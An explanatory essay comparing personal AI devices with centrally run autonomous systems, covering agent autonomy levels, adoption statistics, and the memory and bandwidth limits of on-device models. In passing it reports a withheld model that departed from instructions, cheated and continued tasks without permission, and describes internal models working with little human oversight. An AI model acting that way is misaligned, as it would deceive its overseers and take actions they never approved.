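# Advanced AI as a Personal Device or as an Autonomous System: How the Mode of Delivery Shapes Control and Risk

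## The two pictures of how advanced AI arrives

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to match or overtake human ability disagree about how it will reach everyone else. Some expect a personal device or assistant that each person carries like a smartphone and directs towards their own ends. Others expect an autonomous system that runs in a few data centres (large buildings full of networked computers), works through long tasks without a person approving each step, and usually belongs to a company or a state. An AI system's *delivery mode* is where it runs, who directs it and how much it does unasked.

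Both pictures start from a *model*, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it does with an input. *Inference* means running the trained model to get output. Training a strong model takes an enormous amount of hardware, but inference takes far less, and an ordinary computer can run a small enough model. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model without asking its developer. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, run and retrain. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time, and its developer usually keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access.

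An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* as software that is built around one or more models and acts in some environment, for instance by fetching a web page or clicking a button. A *personal agent* acts for one person, through that person's phone, glasses, computer or accounts.

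### An assistant that each person carries

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, contrasted the two pictures in *Personal Superintelligence*, an open letter of 30 July 2025. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability, and Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have their own, which would use knowledge of its owner's goals to help reach them. He predicted that glasses and similar devices that capture what the wearer sees and hears would become people's main computers. He contrasted this with the view, which he attributed to unnamed others in the industry, that superintelligence "should be directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", leaving humanity to live on a dole. Zuckerberg also said on an earnings call that week that people without smart glasses might one day be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage", Fortune reported (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Meta sells smart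 glasses, so it has a stake in the forecast.

Zuckerberg does not say in the letter that the superintelligence would run on the glasses themselves. He lists the ability to build "massive infrastructure" among Meta's strengths, which suggests that the glasses would capture images and sound while data centres did most of the computing. He also does not promise to release the model's weights. He acknowledges new safety concerns and commits Meta to being careful about what it releases as open source.

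A forecast from nine years earlier also separated the device a person uses from the computers behind it. In May 2016, Navneet Alang reported in The New Republic that Google and Microsoft were betting on a "device-agnostic digital personality that follows you wherever you go". The companies wanted it to predict what a user needed and then carry out the task. Alang wrote that people used phones because a phone was the fastest way to reach their messages, photos and music. An assistant with steady access to the web and to personal data could do that from a watch, a car or a desktop, and the smartphone might then become obsolete. Alang expected all the user's data to be stored in the cloud, on companies' servers.

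Alang was partly quoting Google's chief executive. A month earlier, in *This year's Founders' Letter*, Pichai (2016) had told shareholders that the concept of the device would fade away and that the computer, "whatever its form factor", would become an intelligent assistant. In the next passage, on business customers, he said he expected most of these computing experiences to run in the cloud, so the pocket assistant in this early forecast would not run on the pocket device itself.

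Alang saw a business motive for building an assistant that works on any device. Apple then took 94 per cent of the profits in mobile devices, and such an assistant might weaken Apple's hold on that market. Alang also saw a drawback for users, who can throw away a phone they are tired of but would still find the assistant in every other gadget at home.

### A system that does the work itself

A good first-hand source for the other picture is the charter that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published in 2018. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition mentions neither an owner nor a device, and it leaves open who should direct the systems. The sentence containing it also says that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. That aim is much more generous than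 the dole in Zuckerberg's letter, so his version is best read as a competitor's description.

More recently, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* forecast that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years, with people still setting the direction. If better AI then does more of the research that produces still better AI, the process is called *recursive self-improvement*. It gives developers a reason to use their strongest models in their own research before selling them. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before a public release and sometimes without one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, assumes that the most advanced future systems will all be deployed internally first.

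The value of such a head start depends on *takeoff speed*, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it in clock time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* recounts that his end point was an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra finds both the start and end points hard to define and proposes measuring progress in physical technology instead. She would estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work now done by their scientists and engineers.

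Cotra describes a fast and a slow view of how advanced AI arrives. In the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months through better software alone, then takes months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. In the slow view, AI's self-improvement loop is incomplete until machines also do the physical work of making AI, so the change is more gradual, though it still takes only years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all and think automated science would speed up research modestly or only keep it going at its old rate.

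The disagreement matters for delivery because the speed of progress determines how much a lead in AI matters. Cotra's example is a country with a six-month lead, which could probably impose its will on every other country if six months of AI progress were equivalent to centuries of weapons development. The same reasoning applies to the gap between a model in a laboratory and the version that later reaches a phone. If progress is gradual, the phone's owner has a slightly outdated model, but in a fast takeoff the two versions may hardly be the same kind of thing.

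### Three questions inside one contrast

The two pictures look like opposites because they differ on three separate points at once: where the AI runs, whom it answers to and whether it waits for instructions. In the popular version of the personal picture, the AI runs on its owner's device, takes orders from its owner and waits for them. In the central picture, it runs in a data centre, answers to a company, a state or nobody, and works without being prompted. These features can be combined in other ways. The assistant in Alang's essay, for example, served one person but kept its data on a company's servers and acted before anyone asked.

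Where the model runs is the easiest of these matters to check. Inference happens on the user's own hardware, on a server, or partly on each, and the user can find out which by disconnecting from the network.

It is harder to say who directs the system, because several parties can do so at once. A developer trains habits and refusals into the weights. A company that offers the model as a service adds standing instructions and limits, and the user sets tasks within them. A state may command any of these parties by law, or run the system itself. The system may also pursue something that none of them wanted. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour fits what people intend and value, but this definition does not specify which people. A model can follow its user's wishes against its developer's, or the reverse.

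Researchers use graded scales to describe how much a system does unasked, an idea that predates current AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely, and compares it with the car industry's numbered levels of driving automation. For AI agents, it adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the role left to the user.

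The running example is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. A user acting as an *operator* plans the research and opens the browser, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. With the user as a *collaborator*, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work, but the user can take over the agent's share at any moment. A *consultant* has less control. The agent plans and carries out the research over a long stretch, stopping to ask for preferences and advice, and the user can pause it or request changes but may be unable to take over. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it needs permission in situations designated beforehand as risky, and an *observer* can only watch.

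The first three versions of the agent have the same model, tools and computer, which illustrates the paper's main point that the developer chooses how much autonomy an agent has. Even a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent with only a calculator may run unsupervised in the background all day, while one with a browser, a terminal and a file system may check in with its user constantly.

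The scale begins with a request, which limits how well it applies to personal agents. An assistant that notices a cancelled flight and rebooks the hotel is acting on a standing permission, without a request. The "user" in Feng and colleagues' definition may also be another AI system, so a user can approve a step that no person has seen.

### Four systems on the three scales

The table places four types of system on these scales. A particular product may differ slightly from its type.

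| System | Where it runs | Who directs it | How much it does unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a laptop | The owner's machine | The owner, starting from habits the developer trained in | Whatever the owner sets up, from nothing to long tasks |
| Phone assistant that passes hard requests to a server | The phone for easy requests, a data centre for hard ones | The user sets tasks; the assistant's maker sets limits | Little: mostly answers and short actions on request |
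| Hosted personal agent | The provider's data centre | The user sets goals; the provider sets limits and chooses the model | A good deal, including work between requests |
| Unreleased model inside a laboratory | The developer's data centre | The developer's managers and staff | Anything from single suggestions to long research tasks |

A model that runs on a laptop comes closest to the popular idea of personal AI. Meta released one, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. It has 30 billion parameters, and *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) reported that it can carry out multi-step tasks without internet access on a Mac, or on a PC with a single consumer graphics chip. The download page *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, offers a compressed copy of about 17 gigabytes. Anyone who has the file can keep using it,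 whatever Meta later decides.

The model still reflects Meta's earlier decisions, though. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it is a distillation of Muse, meaning Meta trained it to imitate a larger Meta model. Meta also designed it for agents. A model can therefore be at the personal end of the scales for location and direction and still do a great deal without requiring the user's approval.

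Within one conversation, the phone assistant can use a small model on the phone to set a timer or summarise a message, and send harder requests to a larger model on a server. The owner may not notice the difference, but the server's answers depend on a network connection and on a company's willingness to keep supplying them. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the owner is an operator, since the assistant mostly waits for requests.

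A hosted personal agent may look identical to one that runs on the user's own device, since the user reaches both through the same phone. The agent Zuckerberg described in August 2026 would work for its user around the clock, draw on knowledge of that person's goals, habits and relationships, and be available through several devices, including glasses, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Give Billions a 24/7 Personal Superintelligence*. According to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*, he also promised a "fully private mode" that would keep Meta and other providers from seeing users' information, which an agent running entirely on its user's own hardware would hardly need. The user of a hosted agent is a consultant or an approver, depending on the settings, and is absent for much of the day.

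The models that AI companies use internally are the least like a personal device. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that they can differ considerably from public products built on the same underlying model. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Staff may be able to rewrite a system's instructions, and the system may have permission to edit experimental code, start training runs or call on other AI systems, in some arrangements with very little human oversight. One of the paper's examples is Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then said that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code and that its model Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

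However, a model in a laboratory sometimes works under close human supervision. An engineer who asks it for one function and reads every line is its operator, much like the owner of the phone assistant. The same model may run experiments that night with nobody watching.

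## How smartphones spread and how AI is spreading

The smartphone is the usual model for AI that everyone carries, so its spread is a useful benchmark. Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), 35 per cent of US adults owned a smartphone in May 2011, when Pew first asked. The share reached 91 per cent in 2024 and has stayed there.

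*The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, gives a looser measure for the whole world. It counts people of all ages who use mobile internet on their own device, including simpler phones that can open a web page. The table shows both series, using Pew's last survey of each year. The world figure for 2025 comes from the next edition of the GSMA report, as reported in Newsbeast's *Mobile internet*.

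| Year | US adults who own a smartphone | World population using mobile internet on their own device |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35% | – |
| 2012 | 45% | – |
| 2013 | 58% | – |
| 2014 | 59% | – |
| 2015 | 69% | 33% |
| 2016 | 77% | 38% |
| 2017 | – | 43% |
| 2018 | 77% | 46% |
| 2019 | 81% | 49% |
| 2020 | – | 51% |
| 2021 | 85% | 53% |
| 2022 | – | 55% |
| 2023 | 90% | 56% |
| 2024 | 91% | 58% |
| 2025 | 91% | 59% |
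| 2026 | 91% | – |

The share of Americans with a smartphone rose from about a third to three-quarters in five and a half years. Worldwide, the share was a third in 2015 and still below 60 per cent a decade later. At the end of 2025, more than 18 years after the first iPhone, 56 per cent of people worldwide were going online with their own smartphone. Growth is slowing, with about 160 million people starting to use mobile internet on their own device in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024.

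Income explains much of the difference. *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, counts phones of any kind. More than 95 per cent of people aged ten or over own one in high-income economies and more than 90 per cent in upper-middle-income economies, but only 53 per cent do in low-income economies. ITU reports a wider gap in internet use, at 94 per cent in high-income countries and 23 per cent in low-income ones. Even in the United States, 98 per cent of adults in households earning $100,000 or more own a smartphone, compared with 80 per cent in households earning less than $30,000.

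### Chatbots and personal agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The share of US adults who use it rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 23, then 34, then 44 per cent in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026). About half use a chatbot of some kind, according to Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Chatbots were therefore more widely used three years and three months after ChatGPT's release than smartphones were after almost four years.

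Chatbots' lead is partly due to Pew asking whether people ever use one, which is a much lower bar than having bought a phone. Most smartphone owners use their phones every day, so daily use is the fairer comparison, and chatbots are not clearly ahead on that measure. Only about a quarter of Americans use one daily, including the 4 per cent who use them almost constantly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026).

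ChatGPT use has grown very fast worldwide. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the weekly user counts that OpenAI has disclosed: 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. The latest count is about a quarter of the 4.6 billion people who go online with their own smartphone. Even so, ChatGPT neared a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had first projected, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026).

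Google's Gemini app and Meta AI also have about a billion monthly users each. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* cautions against comparing those counts with ChatGPT's weekly one, since a monthly count also includes people who try the app once and don't return. Adding the three counts would include many people more than once.

Personal agents are much newer. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. On 21 October, Zuckerberg announced that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in about six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. ChatGPT's app took 123 days to pass 10 million downloads, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. But 10 million is under 3 per cent of the two countries' population, and having an account doesn't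 mean relying on the agent. About 25 per cent of Muse's users used it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*, which would be about 2.5 million people. They used it most often for shopping.

OpenAI launched its rival agents, called Dots, on its expensive plans in September. On 2 December the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and extended them to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI did not say how many people use Dots or whether people without a subscription will get them.

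### Why software spreads faster than phones did

For smartphones to spread, operators had to put up many masts and each user had to buy a handset. The share of the world's people living beyond the reach of mobile broadband fell from 19 per cent in 2015 to 4 per cent by 2024. Chatbots arrived after most of that work was done, as a free app or web page on devices people already had. Agents can also use the email accounts, calendars and payment cards that people connected to their phones years ago.

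ChatGPT took three years to reach a billion monthly app users, while Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took between five and eight, PYMNTS noted in June 2026. Those apps also ran on phones people already owned, so existing phones cannot fully explain ChatGPT's faster growth. Some of the apps started when far fewer people owned a smartphone, which explains part of the difference. The rest presumably comes from how many different things a chatbot can do.

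Agents also cost more to run than ordinary apps, because an agent that works all day uses inference all day, while one more user of a map app adds little to its maker's bills. A company can distribute an agent's app overnight, but it still has to build the data centres to run the agent. Zuckerberg called computing power the biggest constraint on taking Muse worldwide, The Daily Upside reported. He wants to make the agent more than ten times cheaper to run within a year and to build enough capacity for more than a billion people over the next few years. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent $2.12 billion more cash than it brought in, and CNA put its planned capital spending for the year at $135 billion to $145 billion.

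### Dearer phones

Those data centres now compete with phones for memory chips. In a forecast of 2 December 2026, reported in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), the market research firm IDC says multiyear contracts and AI orders tie up roughly half of memory makers' available capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost $586 in 2026, up 28.7 per cent, and $682 in 2027. It expects shipments to fall 14 per cent in 2026 and another 12.6 per cent in 2027, to 953 million, the first annual total below a billion since 2012. It does not expect relief before the second half of 2028.

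The cheapest phones face the largest drop in shipments. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to ship about 180 million in 2027. It forecasts that shipments will fall 20.1 per cent in the Middle East and Africa that year but only 3 per cent in the United States, where mobile operators let customers pay in instalments, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

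The size of the slump is uncertain. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects a 6 per cent fall in 2027, about half of IDC's figure. IDC has also revised its forecasts repeatedly. Business Today's *Smartphone prices may stay high through 2028* reported that IDC had predicted a 16.7 per cent fall for 2026, which IDC later changed to 14 per cent. The decline itself is much less in doubt, since shipments of phones under $100 had already fallen by almost 60 per cent year on year in the second quarter of 2026.

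When shipments fall, people who already own a smartphone can keep it for longer and still reach a chatbot running on a server. The shortage mainly hurts people who have yet to buy their first. AI that runs centrally is making phones more expensive for these buyers, who most need cheap ones. At the end of 2025, before the worst of the price rises, an entry-level internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 per cent of a month's income, and 76 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to ITWeb's *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability*. GSMA (2026) warned in September that AI's benefits would stay out of reach for the 3.4 billion people who do not use mobile internet. The GSMA's members sell mobile connections, so it has an interest in cheap handsets, but the prices support its point about the poorest buyers.

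### Slow-moving workplaces

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted a different kind of delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will have large effects on the economy, but that these will take decades because people and institutions change slowly, however quickly the models improve.

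Their argument depends on separating several steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people or firms decide to use them. Diffusion is the next step, in which organisations, habits and laws change around the technology. Their main historical example is factory electrification. Owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after factories had changed their layouts, reorganised work and trained workers for the new methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because regulators and professionals there demand evidence before they trust a system.

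They also warned against reading too much into the number of users. A survey found that 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but many used it so seldom that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Chatbots cost far less to try than personal computers did, so their rapid early adoption shows little about how much people rely on them.

Events since then fit some parts of this argument better than others. Pew found that half of Americans ever use a chatbot and a quarter do so daily, which is the pattern that Narayanan and Kapoor described. CNA reported that some employers have restricted Muse's access over security concerns, the kind of caution they expected from institutions. But business spending has grown faster than slow adoption would suggest. Anthropic took in $17 billion in its latest quarter and OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter, according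 to Mediasat, and PYMNTS attributed Anthropic's lead to its popularity with business customers. Dots are now on by default in the workspaces of OpenAI's large corporate customers. Revenue shows that firms are buying AI, but not whether they have reorganised their work, the step that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take longest.

Slow institutions also affect the two delivery modes unevenly. A personal agent that books medical appointments or files taxes depends on clinics and tax offices accepting it. An AI company that uses a model for its own coding and experiments needs few outsiders to change anything, because it is the developer, employer and customer. Institutional delays could therefore hold back personal agents for years without doing much to slow autonomous systems inside AI companies.

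### Devices built for AI

So far people reach AI mostly through hardware designed for something else. OpenAI's first hardware product, released in July 2026, was a small keypad for programmers. Its first device for the general public is to be a portable, screenless speaker designed with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* that it would have a camera and parts that move by themselves, and would draw on its owner's emails. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* gave an expected price of $200 to $300 and an expected release in early 2027, later than the original target of 2026.

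A phone is less certain. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, expects OpenAI to begin mass production of an "AI agent phone" in the first half of 2027. Kuo argues that only a phone captures a person's location, activity and communications in real time, and that OpenAI needs to control both the hardware and the operating system to offer a complete agent. Muse's first six weeks are some evidence against the second point, since millions of people started using an agent whose maker controls neither. Kuo projects shipments of around 30 million in 2027 and 2028 together. That would be under 2 per cent of the smartphones IDC expects the industry to ship in those years, so even if OpenAI's phone succeeded, most people who use an agent would do so on another company's hardware.

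Smart glasses, a lamp and perhaps earbuds are further off, and OpenAI may cancel some of them. Apple sued the company in July 2026 over alleged theft of trade secrets, and Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thinks the case is already slowing OpenAI's hardware work. OpenAI denies any interest in other companies' secrets. Meta planned to add Muse to its smart glasses in November, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Users would be able to check on the agent's tasks and give it new ones by voice.

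### Access, capability and control

AI is spreading faster than smartphones did, at least as measured by how many people have tried it. Access to the most capable AI is spreading more slowly. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users but only about 100 million paying ones, including business accounts, and only paying users get Dots. Muse is free for most people, though its most advanced models require a subscription.

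The gap between free and paid models can be small for everyday questions. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users GPT-5.6 Luna and subscribers a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the company's own tests, Luna made 62 per cent fewer factual errors than an earlier model and Sol made about 68 per cent fewer, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.

Anyone with enough money could buy the best smartphone on the day it went on sale, but money may not be enough to get the most advanced AI. In September, OpenAI called off the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which too often departed from instructions, tended to cheat and continued tasks without asking permission, TVN24 reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI instead released a cheaper model that was almost as advanced, and for a time nobody outside the company could get its strongest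 one.

Control has spread least of all, and in this respect AI differs from the smartphone. Someone who bought a phone in 2012 owned a computer. Its maker still controlled much about it, including which apps its store carried and how long software updates lasted, but could not easily take the phone back or swap its processor for a cheaper one. A person with a Dot mostly rents a service. The agent does its web tasks on a remote computer, and OpenAI sets the plan, the usage limits and the countries where it works. Europeans had to wait until December for Dots, and in August OpenAI changed the default model for every free ChatGPT user within a week.

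Ninety-one per cent of American adults own a smartphone, and so have a computer of their own, while ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users share one company's computers. The closest AI equivalent to buying a phone is downloading an open-weight model such as Muse Glimmer, though that model needs far more memory than an ordinary phone has.

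## What a phone can run and how far it trails the data centre

Muse Glimmer takes up about 17 gigabytes (GB), but an iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB of working memory, some of which the operating system and other apps use. An app on a 12 GB iPhone can use only about 6 GB for an AI model, according to *Announcing Bonsai 27B* by PrismML, a startup that compresses models. That limit excludes most strong models, and a model that fits may still run slowly.

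### How memory limits size and speed

A model's *parameters* are essentially its weights, and a computer stores each one in a certain number of bits. Eight bits make a byte, so the size of a model is easy to work out:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 0.75 GB. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* reports that Apple compressed most of the weights in its 2025 phone model to 2 bits, so that model was about this size. A model with 20 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 10 GB, which is too much for a phone with 12 GB of memory that is also running other software. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits takes up 500 GB. The largest current models reportedly approach or exceed a trillion parameters (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*), although their developers don't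 publish the figures.

Speed depends on how a language model produces text. It works in *tokens*, which are short pieces of text averaging roughly three-quarters of an English word. When the model reads a prompt, the chip processes all the tokens in parallel and uses each weight it fetches from memory many times. Writing is different, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch the weights from memory, produce one token, and then fetch them all again for the next. Its arithmetic units spend most of that time waiting for data. The top speed is therefore roughly:

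tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

*Memory bandwidth* is how much data can move from memory to the processor each second. The A19 Pro chip in the iPhone 17 Pro has a bandwidth of 76.8 GB per second, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026). The A20 Pro chip in the iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September, has 50 per cent more (Apple, 2026), or about 115 GB per second. The table applies the formula to both phones, assuming that the chip reads every weight for each token.

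| Model | Size of weights | Fits in 6 GB? | Top speed, iPhone 17 Pro | Top speed, iPhone 18 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters at 2 bits | 0.75 GB | Yes | 102 tokens a second | 154 tokens a second |
| 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | Yes | 19 tokens a second | 29 tokens a second |
| 20 billion parameters at 4 bits | 10 GB | No | – | – |
| 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | No | – | – |

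Even if the trillion-parameter model somehow fitted on the newer phone, it would need more than four seconds for each token.

A faster processor does little to raise these limits. Apple doubled the A20 Pro's AI processing power, which should help the phone read long prompts, but the limit on writing speed rose only as much as memory bandwidth did. Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine* notes that a 50 per cent gain in bandwidth would be consistent with a memory connection 96 bits wide instead of 64, though Apple has not disclosed the width.

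Actual speeds are lower than the formula suggests, partly because the model must also reread its *key-value cache* for each new token. This cache sits in memory alongside the weights and stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far. Patel and Singh calculate that, at 16 bits per number, the cache for Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, takes up about half a gigabyte after 4,000 tokens and 17 GB after 128,000. A phone that can answer a short question may therefore run out of memory on a long document or series of actions.

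A data centre has two advantages here. The first is bandwidth. Nvidia's B200 chip moves 8,000 GB per second, about 70 times as much as the iPhone 18 Pro, and operators can split a model too large for one chip across several. The second is that a data centre has many customers, so a server can fetch a weight once and use it to produce the next token for dozens of people, a method called batching. A phone normally serves one person, so it has to fetch the weights again for each token.

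### Storing each weight in fewer bits

The most direct way round the limit is *quantisation*, storing each weight in fewer bits and so less precisely. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, four bits can represent 16, and one bit can represent two. Halving the bits per weight halves the memory a model needs and doubles its top speed. Patel and Singh note that going from 16 bits to 4 quadruples the top speed, about the same gain as two generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips brought.

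In July 2026, PrismML took compression close to its limit with Bonsai 27B, a version of Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The original takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, and a good 4-bit version takes up 18 GB. PrismML's phone version takes up 3.9 GB, or about 1.2 bits per weight. Each weight in its language network is either +1 or −1, which takes one bit, and each group of weights shares a 16-bit scaling factor, which brings the average to 1.125 bits. The part of the model that processes images uses 4 bits per weight. A larger version for laptops also allows weights of zero and takes up 5.9 GB.

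The compression costs some quality. PrismML tested all three models on 15 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and published these average scores out of 100:

| Ability | Original model | Laptop version (5.9 GB) | Phone version (3.9 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Using tools and acting as an agent | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
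| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Understanding images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

The phone version keeps 90 per cent of the original's overall score, but the losses are uneven. Its tool-use score falls by 14 points. PrismML describes tool use as staying within a few points of the original, which is a fair description only of the laptop version. The phone version's scores for following instructions and understanding images fall almost as much. A personal agent needs these abilities to read a screen, pick a button and carry out what its owner asked, and a mistake at one step can spoil all the later ones.

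According to PrismML, the phone version generates about 11 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro, a little over half the formula's ceiling of about 20. Notebookcheck's *AI without the cloud*, citing PrismML's technical paper, reports that a full battery lasts for about 67,000 tokens and that the chip slows down to avoid overheating after a little over five minutes of continuous use.

Those figures matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and some averaged 20,000 tokens per answer as early as 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. At 11 tokens a second, one such answer would take half an hour, and three would use up most of the battery. PrismML argues that running a model locally reduces the added cost of a hundred-step task to zero. Running it locally does remove the cloud provider's per-token fee, but the task still drains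 the battery and keeps the owner waiting.

According to Notebookcheck, PrismML's chief executive told CNBC that Apple was among the companies testing the compressed models and that the talks were very early. In July there was no ready-made app for ordinary users.

### Keeping most of the model in storage

Apple has taken another approach in its own software. A phone has far more storage than working memory. The iPhone 18 Pro has at least 256 GB of storage, called *flash*, which holds photos and apps and keeps its contents when the phone is off. Flash is much slower than working memory, so a model can't normally run from it.

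A *mixture-of-experts* model divides its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. This makes it faster, because the chip reads only the active experts. It normally doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be ready.

In 2026, Apple introduced a family of five Apple Foundation Models (AFM), which it built with Google. Two run on its devices. AFM 3 Core is a conventional model with 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced, for Apple's more powerful devices, has 20 billion parameters but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The full model stays in flash storage. When a request arrives, a small part of the model uses the request to select a set of experts, which the phone loads into working memory alongside the weights that every request uses. The model then generates its response with that set, selecting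 a new one only periodically. Choosing experts per request instead of per token means the phone moves much less data out of slow storage.

Apple's announcement does not give the number of bits per weight. At 4 bits, the full model would need 10 GB of flash, but the 4 billion active parameters would need only 2 GB of working memory. An iPhone 18 Pro could then generate at most about 58 tokens a second, or about 230 with 1 billion active parameters. But the model can use only a fifth of its weights at any moment, so it presumably performs worse than a 20-billion-parameter model that keeps all its weights in memory.

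Apple's published results for this model are about speech. With 1 billion active parameters, it scored 4.15 out of 5 for voice quality, compared with 3.87 for Apple's existing system. Human judges preferred its dictation 44.7 per cent of the time and the existing system's 17.6 per cent of the time. Apple compared the written answers of AFM 3 Core only with those of the previous phone model, so its results do not measure how far its phone models trail its server models.

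### What Apple still sends to servers

Apple's other three models run on servers in Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple designed to process requests without storing users' data. AFM 3 Cloud handles general tasks, a second model generates and edits images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles the most demanding work, including complex reasoning and using tools as an agent. Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

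Apple's support pages list features that rely on these server models, including Siri AI (the new version of its assistant), Image Playground, and photo-editing tools that remove objects or extend a picture beyond its edges. Users can also call the models from Shortcuts, Apple's app for automating tasks, and outside developers can use them in their own apps. Apple plans to limit how much people can use these features and to charge for additional access. The limits may depend on how complex a request is and on demand at the time.

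A phone can turn its owner's speech into text and read a reply aloud on its own, but the harder reasoning in between often happens in a data centre. Apple has more reason than most companies to avoid relying on data centres, since it makes the phones, designs their chips and advertises privacy. It still sends agentic work to servers, which is good evidence that phones can't yet do this work well enough.

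### Small models for single tasks

Phones do much better on narrow jobs. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) describes an automated system that builds a model for one task on one type of phone. The system measures what the phone can handle, searches 27 combinations of small models and precision levels, and trains the promising ones on examples written by a larger model. The resulting phone models beat two frontier models on five of ten tasks and matched them on three others.

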